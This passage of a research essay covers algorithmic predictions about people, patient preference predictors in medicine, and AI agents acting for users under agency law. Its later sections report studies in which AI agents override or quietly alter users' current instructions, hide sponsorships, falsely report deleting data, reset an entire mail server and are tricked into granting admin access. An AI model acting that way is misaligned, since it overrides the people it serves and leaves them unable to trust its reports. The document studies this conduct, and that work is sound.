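The most useful evidence of whether a prediction describes someone comes from before the prediction, but their memory of that time may be unreliable. If people can invent reasons why a wrong advertising profile fits them, they can also reinterpret their past to fit a label. An old diary is better evidence than memory, as is the opinion of a friend who hasn't heard about the prediction.

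A platform could test across many users whether predictions create something new in people or help them discover what was already there. Suppose Sharely gives one group of users its real predictions about them, a second group believable predictions drawn at random, and a third group none. If the real and random predictions change how people describe themselves by the same amount, accuracy makes no difference, which would point to creation. If only the real predictions still fit people's descriptions of themselves six months later, at least some people have probably discovered something. A comparison between groups wouldn't settle Alice's own case.

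Summers and colleagues ran part of this test. Their labels were not based on anyone's behaviour, so the change in people's ratings can't have been a discovery drawn from real data about them. But the labels had to be plausible, so they didn't create a trait from nothing either. Rebecca Reczek, one of the researchers, gives the example of someone who hikes occasionally, sees a targeted advert for hiking boots, and feels more outdoorsy. The advert exaggerates a trait the person already had. Much of what people call finding themselves through a feed may be the same kind of exaggeration.

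A person's sense of who she is can still be her own even if a prediction helped to create it. If an occasional hiker buys boots after seeing an advert, then goes out every weekend and loves it, she has reasons to call herself outdoorsy that don't depend on the advert. If she never enjoyed a walk, the prediction would be her only reason. It also matters whether she would still stand behind this view of herself if she knew how it arose, as it does for any desire that a system helped to produce.

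Accepting a description can also discourage people from changing. The label was fairly accurate for the people with little interest in the outdoors, yet after seeing it they felt even less outdoorsy than similar people who saw the same advert without it. If Sharely describes Alice as someone who goes out instead of studying, it may be right about the past year. But if she accepts that this is what she is like, not just what she has done, she has a new reason to stop trying to learn French. If she does stop, the prediction will look more accurate than it was when Sharely made it.

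### How users explain their feeds to themselves

Most platforms don't tell people why they see a given post, so users come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. Brown cites several studies that found these theories to be common and often inaccurate, so he expects mistakes like Farah's.

People's folk theories about how an algorithm works also change what they do. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) describes an online experiment in which participants, including older ones, behaved significantly differently depending on what they were told about how the algorithm worked and whether they would receive personalised recommendations. In a survey afterwards, participants said that on the platforms they use, they sometimes try to help the algorithm and sometimes hide information from it.

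A feed is a less reliable description of a person who is trying to influence it. Suppose Alice thinks Sharely judges her by what she lingers on, so she scrolls quickly past photos of her ex and pauses on posts about French films. A month later her feed is full of French films, and she concludes that she must really love them. She may, but the feed partly reflects her efforts to shape it. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a review of research on workplace AI, notes a similar loop on social media, where people's understanding of a system influences how they present themselves, which can change how they see themselves.

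### What an explanation needs to say

Brown's remedy is explainable recommendation, in which systems tell users why they are seeing something. Some systems produce the explanation after making the recommendation and reveal little about the model behind it. Others use models that people can interpret from the start. Brown thinks that, to help users know themselves, an explanation must make clear what "similar" means. "Users like you have engaged with this" doesn't help Hao, who needs to know whether "like you" refers to his behaviour or his neighbourhood or, if both, how much each counted.

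He acknowledges several obstacles. Research on explainable AI has concentrated on decisions such as credit scores and parole, where unfairness is easier to see. Complex models are hard to explain in terms people understand, and there is no agreement on what counts as an explanation. The models that rank current feeds are even harder to explain, because they may use no features that engineers have specified.

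The advert experiments suggest that an explanation can itself act as a label. The same restaurant advert attracted students more when its caption mentioned their online activity. Marketers therefore have a reason to offer flattering, vague explanations. The Conversation's article suggests that the AdChoices icon, which the industry introduced partly to reassure people about targeting, may strengthen the labelling effect. A good explanation would make the label easy to reject. If a post is marked only "Recommended for you", Farah has to supply the reason herself. If she is told "You live in Whitechapel, and this post is popular there", she has no reason to doubt that she is a progressive.

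Even an accurate explanation of a recommendation explains only why the system made it. If Hao learns that the recommendation came mostly from his viewing history, he still has to decide whether he watched those videos out of attraction, curiosity or boredom. If the person who watched for twelve seconds wasn't paying attention, she can't interpret that view any better than the recommender can.

### Control and discovery

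Brown sees a drawback to giving people more control over their feeds, though it might seem to solve many of these problems. A feed that perfectly follows a person's stated wishes can only reflect what she already knows she wants. If House had been able to specify everything she wanted to hear, she would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist, and would have had less reason to ask herself the question it raised.

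He thinks the conflict is avoidable, because House was helped by seeing that a system had grouped her with certain other people. Controls interfere with this only if they remove or hide such groupings. If someone asks for ten random cooking articles a day, the system doesn't have to compare her with anyone. But a platform could keep making comparisons and tell users about them. Brown suggests telling a user in a survey that she often engages with content popular with the LGBTQ+ community, and asking whether she would like more of it. A recommender that users talk to could offer to describe the other readers who like the same cooking articles.

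These suggestions would give users more control and information, but the survey question is also a very personal label. Someone who isn't ready to think about her sexuality, or who shares a screen with her family, may not want to see it. House came across a playlist and drew the conclusion herself, in her own time. A less intrusive option would be to show the groupings only to people who ask for them, and to leave a small part of each feed unaffected by the user's instructions. Alice could then fill most of her evening with French lessons and still discover a band she has never heard of.

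## Whether an accurate prediction can stand in for a decision

Suppose the AI agent that bought Alice's concert tickets without asking her had correctly predicted that she would have said yes. One could argue that the agent merely saved her the trouble of deciding. Medical ethicists have debated a similar argument for years, because hospitals often treat patients who can't make decisions, and under the usual rule other people should choose what the patient would have chosen.

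### Deciding as the patient would have decided

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors revived her, but six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

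Substituted judgement means deciding for someone according to what they would have chosen. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, place it second of three steps in a widely accepted order. Any wishes the patient expressed beforehand, ideally in a written advance directive, come first. Otherwise her surrogate (the person deciding for her, usually a relative) works out what she would have wanted from her values and past choices. If these are unknown, the surrogate does what is best for her.

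Most people never write an advance directive, so relatives often have to guess what they would want. Researchers test these guesses by asking someone which treatments they would want in an imaginary situation and asking a relative to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed this research in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* and found that relatives were wrong about a third of the time. Earp and colleagues describe relatives as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. Both could be right, since relatives may do better when nearly everyone would want the same thing. Many relatives also suffer guilt and doubt about their decisions for years.

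### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education and other characteristics, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would have wanted.

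Suppose 700 out of 1,000 women of S's age and background would refuse artificial feeding in her condition. The predictor would then give a 70% chance that S would refuse it. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler considered three uses for such a prediction. It could help doctors and relatives discuss the decision, settle the matter unless a relative objected, or settle the matter unless someone had a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicted with the patient's values.

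Critics object that the 70% figure has nothing to do with S's own reasons. She would hardly have reasoned that she should refuse because most women like her would. On a strong version of this objection, people deciding for her should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she would have considered herself. She may also have cared about how others decide for her, and might have preferred to leave the decision to her husband even if a computer would predict her choice correctly more often.

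The figure can still be useful evidence even if the objection is right. If S's husband has no idea what she wanted, learning that most similar women would refuse should affect his guess. But it would be strange to call that guess her decision, for much the same reason that Alice can't find out from other users' behaviour whether she still intends to learn French.

### Predicting from the patient's own records

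Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, partly to meet this objection. It would be a large language model fine-tuned on one person, which means that engineers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on material by or about her. The material could include:

- emails, blog posts, social media activity and medical records
- her answers to questions about imaginary treatments
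- her choices in exercises that make her trade one good against another, such as a longer life against less pain
- answers from relatives about what she would want

Engineers could also combine this with population data, and give some sources more influence by training the system on them more often. The system would estimate which treatment S would want, how she would want others to decide, and how sure she would be of both. It might predict that she would have wanted the feeding to continue, although most similar women wouldn't.

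The bioethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that a language model can't understand the reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. They add that a model can offer reasons for people to assess. For example, it might point to a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who could no longer speak after a stroke.

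Such an email would be very useful to John's family. But its value comes from what John wrote, and they could read it without a model's prediction.

### Decisive records and thin ones

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family should look at that evidence, and if the records contain none, the model has no personal information to base a prediction on.

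Marchegiani imagines a woman who has severe brain damage after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and serious conversation with a close friend, she wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed like that. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But training strips away the date, the recipient and whether she was joking, which her family would need to know to interpret the remark.

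If she never wrote about anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer based on patterns in its general training text. It then works like the population predictor, but its answer looks personal and may even imitate her way of writing.

In a more realistic case, the evidence is mixed. For years the woman belonged to a church that forbids withdrawing life support in such cases, and she often repeated its view. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she hid them from her family. A model trained to continue her text will probably repeat the view that appears most often in it.

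Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. Software would convert each passage in the patient's records into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It would write one statement in favour of the treatment and one against, convert these too, and find the passages closest to each. Relatives and doctors would see the patient's exact words, with dates and sources. The tool is more transparent but less private, because a search through the patient's messages could reveal an affair to her husband.

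The dilemma is a strong argument against a system that gives a verdict with no evidence, but it doesn't account for cases where many small clues add up. S may never have mentioned artificial feeding but may have often talked about dependence, pain and her grandmother's last years. An old friend could make a good guess from these remarks without being able to name one that settles the question, and a model might too. Relatives who are shown the same remarks may not weigh them well.

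Marchegiani accepts that only experiments can show how accurate a model would be without direct evidence. She argues that its developers should compare it with the search tool as well as with relatives, and that it would have to be much more accurate to justify the loss of transparency. That seems fair. Earp and colleagues would use the predictor alongside relatives and doctors, and it may be most useful for patients who have nobody to speak for them.

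### How accurate the predictions are

Starke and Jox have since helped build an early personalised predictor, using other machine-learning methods. Earp and colleagues report that its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as that of relatives or slightly better.

They also cite a study in which language models used two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 people and predicted their answers to a social survey with about 85% accuracy. They suggest this would be much better than most relatives do, but the comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time (an invented figure), a simulation would score 85% by matching 68% of their answers, which is about how often relatives are right.

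Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, ran a much broader test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, asked it to answer new questions as that person, and compared its answers with the person's own. They also tried giving the model less information.

| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
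|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close the copy's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the copy is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the copies distinguish people who would give higher answers from those who would give lower ones. Compared with demographic facts alone, the full set of answers improved the correlation, though it stayed weak, and made no significant difference to accuracy. Judged by accuracy, the personal copies were therefore hardly better than a population predictor.

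Peng and colleagues identify five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the copies' answers varied too little, and were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: they were also closer to answers based only on demographic facts than to people's real answers.
- Representation bias: copies were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views.
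- Ideological bias: they were more trusting of other people and more favourable to some uses of technology, such as hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: they knew facts that people didn't know and avoided common errors of reasoning.

Starke and Jox had worried that a model would default to the most common view in its training text. Earp and colleagues called this a technical problem that engineers could fix. They may be right, but these copies had the problem. It would matter most for patients with unusual wishes, who could benefit most from a personal predictor. If S wanted the feeding to continue and most women like her didn't, a copy with this fault might predict that she would refuse it.

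The test is limited because it covered subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods, which are very different from artificial feeding. Most of the results also come from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Four alternatives, including GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the survey data, did no better overall, but newer models might.

Other studies used questions closer to medical decisions:

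- *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of treatment choices from a sample of earlier ones, but the patients were simulated. In an experiment that varied the size of the sample, accuracy rose from 53% with five questions to 64% with ten, and then levelled off.
- In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), showing language models 20 of a person's moral choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A simple model fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time in one version of the task and 76% in another.

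These results suggest that a fairly small number of a person's choices in similar cases can be useful for predicting what they would choose. But collecting those choices means asking the person beforehand. In response to proposals of this kind, Marchegiani argues that if people are willing to answer such questions, the time would be better spent helping them write a directive.

Nobody can directly check a prediction about S, because she can't answer and may never recover. Even if she does recover, her illness may have changed what she wants, so her answer might differ from the one she would have given before. Studies therefore test predictors on people who can still answer, usually about situations they have only imagined.

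### What a correct prediction would match

It is also unclear whether a predictor should identify the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values, a question the philosopher Ben Schwan raised. Earp and colleagues favor the one that fits her values. If a morbid fear of needles always stopped someone from agreeing to intravenous medicine, they don't think doctors should withhold it once he is unconscious.

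This resembles Watson's distinction between what moves people and what they value, and it is a sensible way to treat an unconscious patient. But it makes accuracy harder to measure, because researchers can check a prediction against what someone chooses but have to interpret what that person values.

While the patient was awake and competent, he could refuse the drip out of fear, and doctors would generally have to accept that. If the predictor now recommends the drip, the recommendation may well serve his values, but it reverses the decision he would have made.

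### Satisfying a preference and respecting a decision

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) argues that even if a predictor were always right, following it would not amount to respecting the patient's autonomy, because respecting autonomy involves more than giving people the treatment they prefer.

Annoni concludes that matching a patient's preferences isn't enough to respect their autonomy, partly because of what this would imply for patients who can still decide. If giving an unconscious patient what she would have chosen were enough, the same should apply to a conscious one. A doctor who rightly believed that a patient would prefer a placebo could then give him one without telling him and still claim to have respected his autonomy, which is plainly wrong.

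Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and depends on the circumstances. If a patient can choose, her current choice takes priority, and deceiving her undermines it however well the treatment suits her. If she can't, following the values she held when competent respects her more than ignoring them. They add that requiring explicit consent to each specific act would count against many accepted practices, such as emergency treatment of unconscious people, repeat prescriptions, and research on stored samples from donors who gave only general consent.

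This reply deals with the placebo case, but it concedes an important point to Annoni. If a competent patient's choice takes priority over even a perfect prediction of it, the choice must matter for some reason besides what it reveals about her preferences. According to Marchegiani, Annoni later made this explicit by requiring that patients express their preferences "through some specific act of self-determination".

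Funer and Hempeler quote a similar point that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock made about advance directives. Buchanan and Brock call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that someone who writes one is making a decision as well as providing evidence of what she would choose. A signature on a contract works the same way. Proving to a court that someone would certainly have signed if asked would not bind her to the contract.

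Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the practice. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty requires the patient to make the decision herself, so neither a prediction nor a relative's guess can provide it. A better prediction does help with authenticity, which depends on whether the decision fits her preferences.

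Annoni doesn't oppose building predictors. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), he suggests that they could honour a patient's unique identity and ease the burden of the decision on her family. Both are good reasons to use a predictor, and we can accept them without claiming that the patient made the decision.

### Correctness, benefit and will

Suppose the prediction is that S would want the feeding to continue, and the hospital continues it. People might defend this with any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

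| Claim | What would make it true | Does it depend on S's prior consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is correct | S would have chosen to continue, or continuing fits her values | No, although the use of her private records may need it |
| Acting on it benefits S | Continuing is good for her | No |
| Acting on it exercises her will | She did something earlier that authorised it | Yes |

Any of these can be true without the others. If S would have chosen to continue only to spare her parents, the prediction could be correct even if the feeding did her no good. The man who fears needles benefits from a drip he would have refused. If S had signed a directive at 20 refusing artificial feeding, then changed her mind without updating it, the hospital would be following a decision she made, but not the one she would make now.

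S could also have agreed in advance that doctors should follow a predictor. That would give its result some of her authority, much as if she had appointed her husband to decide. But she would have chosen who or what settles the question, not the answer. Her authorisation would be weaker if she had no idea how the predictor worked or which records it used.

Many people might give such consent. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people. If a car accident left them unable to decide, 78.9% would want doctors to consult a predictor, and 15.2% would not. These figures are a good reason to offer people the option, but they don't show that S agreed to it. Inferring her consent from what most people want would repeat the original problem, because a prediction about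 S would again take the place of something she did.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using a personalised predictor to draft a directive while the person is still well, so that she can correct and approve it. Her approval would turn the prediction into a real decision, and the draft would save her some work. The main risk is that people sign whatever the draft contains, just as some users find reasons to accept a wrong advertising profile. Asking her to choose between two opposite drafts might make her think harder.

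Funer and Hempeler want at least as much effort put into directives and planning as into prediction. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning affects treatment decisions at the end of life. But a directive that doctors never find is still a decision the patient made. If doctors don't follow it, that is a reason to improve hospitals' procedures, and doesn't make a prediction equivalent to the patient's decision.

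Doctors can be right to treat a patient who hasn't decided to be treated. If an unconscious man is bleeding to death, they should operate. A good prediction that he would agree strengthens the case for operating, but it doesn't mean that he chose the operation.

### When the person can answer

The case for predicting S's wishes depends on her being unable to answer. If a patient will wake from an anaesthetic in two hours, it is usually best to wait and ask him, unless the delay would harm him.

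*What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) raises the possibility that doctors might one day use predictors to overrule the considered wishes of competent patients, though it doesn't recommend this. People often misjudge what they will do or enjoy, which gives the idea some appeal. But a prediction can improve a competent patient's decision without replacing it, because she can hear the prediction, ask what it is based on, and accept or reject it.

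Alice can answer too. Suppose her agent estimates a 95% chance that she would buy the tickets, and its estimates are reliable. If it never asks in such cases, about one time in twenty it will buy something she would have refused. Asking would prevent those mistakes. It would also matter the other nineteen times, because she would then have chosen the tickets herself.

Alice may not have an answer until the agent asks. The question might remind her that she had promised herself a weekend of French. If the agent predicts her answer instead of asking, she will not have considered that promise, even if the agent correctly predicts what she would have said after considering it.

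Nobody wants to be asked to approve every pint of milk, but Alice could avoid most of the questions by telling the agent beforehand what it may buy. She would then have made the decision herself, which the agent's predictions can't do for her even if they have all been correct.

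## Judging what an AI agent does on a person's behalf

When Alice's AI agent buys tickets without asking her, there may be no act of hers to examine, unlike when she taps an advert.

*A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) describes how agents change a platform's task. A feed usually has to infer what a user wants from her past behaviour. An agent is given an explicit goal, such as two seats under £40 each on Saturday, and can compare several ticket sites at once. Eye-catching layouts and countdown clocks matter less because no person is looking at them. Sun expects people to delegate purchases, such as Alice's ticket, where the outcome is what matters, but not entertainment, such as the concert itself, which is valuable only to the person who experiences it.

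Her will can enter such a purchase in four ways:

- Through a mandate, which is the authority she gives the agent to act, with its limits. She might let it spend up to £80 on two tickets for Saturday.
- Through values she has given the agent, such as "I love live music, but not on evenings when I study".
- Through the power to stop it, if the agent tells her what it is about to buy and then waits.
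- Through ratification, which means accepting an act carried out in her name, after the fact and knowing what was done.

A mandate comes closest to an ordinary decision, because the purchase results from something Alice decided. The power to stop the agent does less to make the purchase her decision. If Alice has a veto and never uses it, she is like Black in Frankfurt's example, since the purchase would have gone ahead in the same way without her. She may be responsible for letting it happen, but only if she knew about it and had a real chance to say no. If the notification arrived while she was asleep, we can't infer anything from her silence.

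### Authority and ratification in law

The law of agency sets out when one person's act binds another. In the American version, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues summarise it in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a principal indicates that an agent should act on her behalf, the agent agrees, and the principal keeps the right to control what the agent does. If the agent stays within the authority the principal gave, she bears the consequences, even of decisions she would not have made herself.

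The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law that courts widely follow, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act this way. He has apparent authority if someone else reasonably believes this because of what the principal has said or done. Suppose Alice tells a ticket seller that Brandon buys on her behalf, and later privately tells Brandon to stop. She may still be legally bound to pay for tickets he orders against her wishes, because the seller had no way of knowing about the change.

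If Brandon had neither kind of authority, Alice can still ratify what he did, which gives the purchase the same legal effect as if she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify it by saying so, or by behaving in a way that implies consent, such as using the tickets. Under the Restatement, however, she must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the tickets and refuse the booking fee. She also can't ratify the purchase after circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the deal would be unfair.

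The knowledge requirement is also a good test of whether Alice has made a purchase her own in more than a legal sense. A receipt shows the price and the date. It probably doesn't show that the agent chose the concert because she had lingered on party photos, or that the seller paid the agent's maker a commission. If either fact would have made her send the tickets back, her acceptance does little to make the purchase her own. The same is true if she keeps them only because the seller gives no refunds.

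When Alice approves a purchase after the fact, even with full knowledge, she takes responsibility for it, but that doesn't mean she chose it. Accepting one purchase doesn't by itself authorise the next. However, someone who keeps accepting similar acts without complaint gives an agent some reason to think she wants more. If Alice likes the band but dislikes how she got the tickets, she should say so the first time.

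### Acting through a proxy

Philosophers call the same practice proxy action, in which one person's act counts as another's. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) gives the examples of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. On this account, principal and proxy both contribute to a collective act, and they are responsible because they take part in it intentionally.

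This explains how the landlord can sell a house while she is asleep. She put it on the market, knowing what estate agents do. Alice takes part in a similar way if she tells her AI agent which tickets to buy. If she only installed an app that has been recording her behaviour, it is hard to find anything she intentionally took part in.

The proxy's side of the relationship is harder to apply to software. An estate agent knows he is selling someone's house, but it is doubtful whether an AI agent intentionally takes part in anything. If it doesn't, only the people who built or run the AI agent can share responsibility with Alice.

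### Why AI agents fit agency law badly

Cheong and colleagues argue that today's AI agents can't fill the legal role, partly because it is unclear whom they work for. Alice's instructions compete with the model's training, the policies of the company that runs it, and instructions from the app's developer that she never sees. An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight for under $300. At best, the agent represents the airline and the customer is the third party, even though the agent seems to be serving the customer. Likewise, if Alice asks an assistant on the ticket seller's website to buy for her, she is dealing with the seller rather than her own representative.

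The law also expects agents to fulfil certain duties, and Cheong and colleagues find failures in each of the four they examine:

- Loyalty: in a test of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.
- Disclosure: an agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names, although they were still in the text it was working from.
- Care: an agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. There is also no profession of AI agents whose normal standards a court could apply.
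- Obedience: agents miss instructions, especially in long tasks, and can't reliably tell who is giving them. In one case, a false display name was enough to obtain an administrator's access.

The threat of liability keeps many human agents honest, but an AI agent has no money or reputation to lose. Because several companies shape its behaviour, it is difficult to prove which one caused a bad purchase. Employers are liable for what their employees do within the scope of their jobs, but this rule is hard to apply to an AI agent because courts determine that scope partly by considering personal motives, which software doesn't have. Cheong and colleagues suggest dividing duties among the companies involved, making them strictly liable for some kinds of harm, and keeping records that show who influenced what.

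Some of these failures may become rarer as models improve. Divided loyalty is harder to fix, because a company that runs an agent for millions of people will always have some say in how the agent behaves.

A purchase made with software can still be a person's own. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, if Alice tells a program to buy two particular tickets, she has bought them, much as if she had used a vending machine. The comparison becomes less convincing as Alice leaves more of the choices to the program.

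### Three instructions

How much the agent decides depends on what Alice has told it. The table applies the four checks to two instructions and to an agent that relies only on her past behaviour.

| Check | "Buy these tickets" | "Buy what I would like" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered the purchase? | Her request, though a feed may have prompted it | She set the task, but the agent picked the concert and the moment | A pattern in her past behaviour |
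| Does she endorse it? | Yes, if she still wants the tickets when the agent pays | She endorses letting the agent choose, but hasn't considered this concert | Not beforehand; she can only ratify it |
| Did her own reasons lead to it? | Yes, if she had some and the agent keeps to her terms | Only as far as the agent's measure of what she likes reflects them | No, even if she had good reasons to go |
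| Did a system produce the endorsement? | Perhaps, if a feed gave her the wish | Perhaps, as she gets used to what the agent buys | Perhaps, if she approves because the tickets are already hers |

An instruction like "Buy these tickets" can stop matching what the user wants before the agent pays. Suppose the seats cost £30 each when Alice gives the instruction, but £55 with fees when the agent reaches the checkout. A friend buying them for her would ring her, so the agent needs to know which changes she would want to hear about. The agent can also faithfully carry out an instruction that was never a good expression of her will. If she gives it while the party photos are still on her screen, the agent may make matters worse by taking away the few minutes at the checkout when she might have thought of her French.

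"Buy what I would like" leaves the agent to work out what that means. In Sun's example, an agent told to "Buy a reliable laptop for work" might look for something it can measure, such as the lowest price with decent reviews, and ignore the weight, the look and the brands the buyer trusts. When choosing a concert, it might go by how often Alice plays a band's music and miss that she would happily hear a worse band if Brandon were free that night. Sun proposes that the agent ask questions before it buys, though many people don't know exactly what they prefer. A vague instruction also makes it hard to say when the agent has gone too far, because Alice might like almost any concert. Standing policies, such as keeping Tuesdays for French, help because both she and the agent can check whether a purchase breaks them.

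With no instruction at all, the agent can at most predict what Alice wants, and even an accurate prediction isn't her decision. She can only reject or accept the purchase afterwards, and her acceptance is easy to get once the tickets are in her account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 people like Alice would say yes if the agent asked, and 60 would keep the tickets if it bought them without asking. The company could report that 60% of customers were happy to accept, but at least 40 of those 60 people would have turned the tickets down if asked first. An agent without instructions could still help while leaving the decision to Alice, such as by reserving two seats free of charge until she answers.

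### What people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The 45 tasks covered nine areas of life, and answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%.

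People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, and those who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted it to do less. People overall trusted a human-AI team (3.43 on a five-point scale) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

Many people wanted the agent to do the work but leave the final decision to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this pattern, which they call bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say. Others may have taken that for granted, so it would be risky to assume they would let the agent act without approval. The participants were also describing imagined agents, and most had a positive view of AI.

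### What OpenClaw users found

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using OpenClaw. They classified each post by which human value was at stake, which part of the agent it concerned, and whether the user's experience supported that value.

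Posts about users' goals and state of mind while the agent worked for them were mostly favourable, with the value supported in 77.3% of them. The figure was 44.4% for posts about what the agent could access and who controlled that access, and 35.3% for posts about what it consumed and what that cost. One user found that the agent was running a paid model 48 times a day just to check whether anything was scheduled.

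That user had authorised some tasks, but had probably never considered what the agent would do between them. Alice could have the same problem if she asked her agent to look out for concerts. An £80 limit on tickets would not limit the bill for searching ticket sites every half hour, so a mandate has to cover the agent's own costs as well as its purchases. It also has to change as the agent's access grows. Ma and colleagues found that people who were pleased with what OpenClaw did often gave it more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

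These figures describe posts, not users, and people may be more likely to post when something has gone very well or very badly. The language model also coded some categories less reliably than others.

### When history overrides a new request

An agent can also override a user's clear, current instruction without her permission because of what it has learnt about her from earlier exchanges. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, calls this relational schema lock-in.

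The user's permission makes a large difference. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn, and so told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Alice could similarly ask her agent to refuse any concert that falls on a French evening. If she hasn't, an agent that refuses on those grounds replaces her decision with its idea of her.

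To see how often models do this, Yang had six of them talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove a senior employee. In some conversations, the executive defended the decision, then asked for an email offering the job back. In others, the executive came to regret it, then asked for an announcement that ruled out the employee's return. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 of its runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without any earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation was what led models to withhold them.

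Even when the models wrote a message, they didn't always follow the instruction. Of the 197 messages, 71 contained changes the executive hadn't requested, mostly softer wording. In another scenario, a founder decided during a long conversation to keep a company private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 36, the model's email announced a pause or a delay instead.

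Yang then tested what people do with such a message. In an imaginary scenario, 360 participants invested $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter to attract other investors. Later they chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The researchers had scripted all the assistant's replies. Of the 60 people who received the letter they had asked for, 53 sent it. Another 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment, and nothing pointed out the change. Forty-five of them sent it, and seven sent a real cancellation.

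People who received the altered letter rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision, or to try to change their minds, than people whose assistant had obeyed. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 who had sent the altered letter still said they wanted to cancel, so the letter they sent didn't match what they wanted. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment. They may have noticed the change and liked it, or the letter may have changed their minds. Some might have come to prefer suspension anyway, since 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also did.

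A more open approach also had a drawback. When the assistant asked whether people wanted to hear its view before going ahead, only 60.7% sent a letter, compared with 88.3% when it obeyed. The question may have got in their way or given them a useful chance to reconsider.

The experiment used a fictional investment and a single task, and Yang didn't test memory that carries over between sessions. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent followed its instructions just because it completed a task. If Alice tells her agent to cancel her tickets and it exchanges them for a later date, she could get the same cheerful message that everything is done.

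### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in real use by using language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and at the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto.

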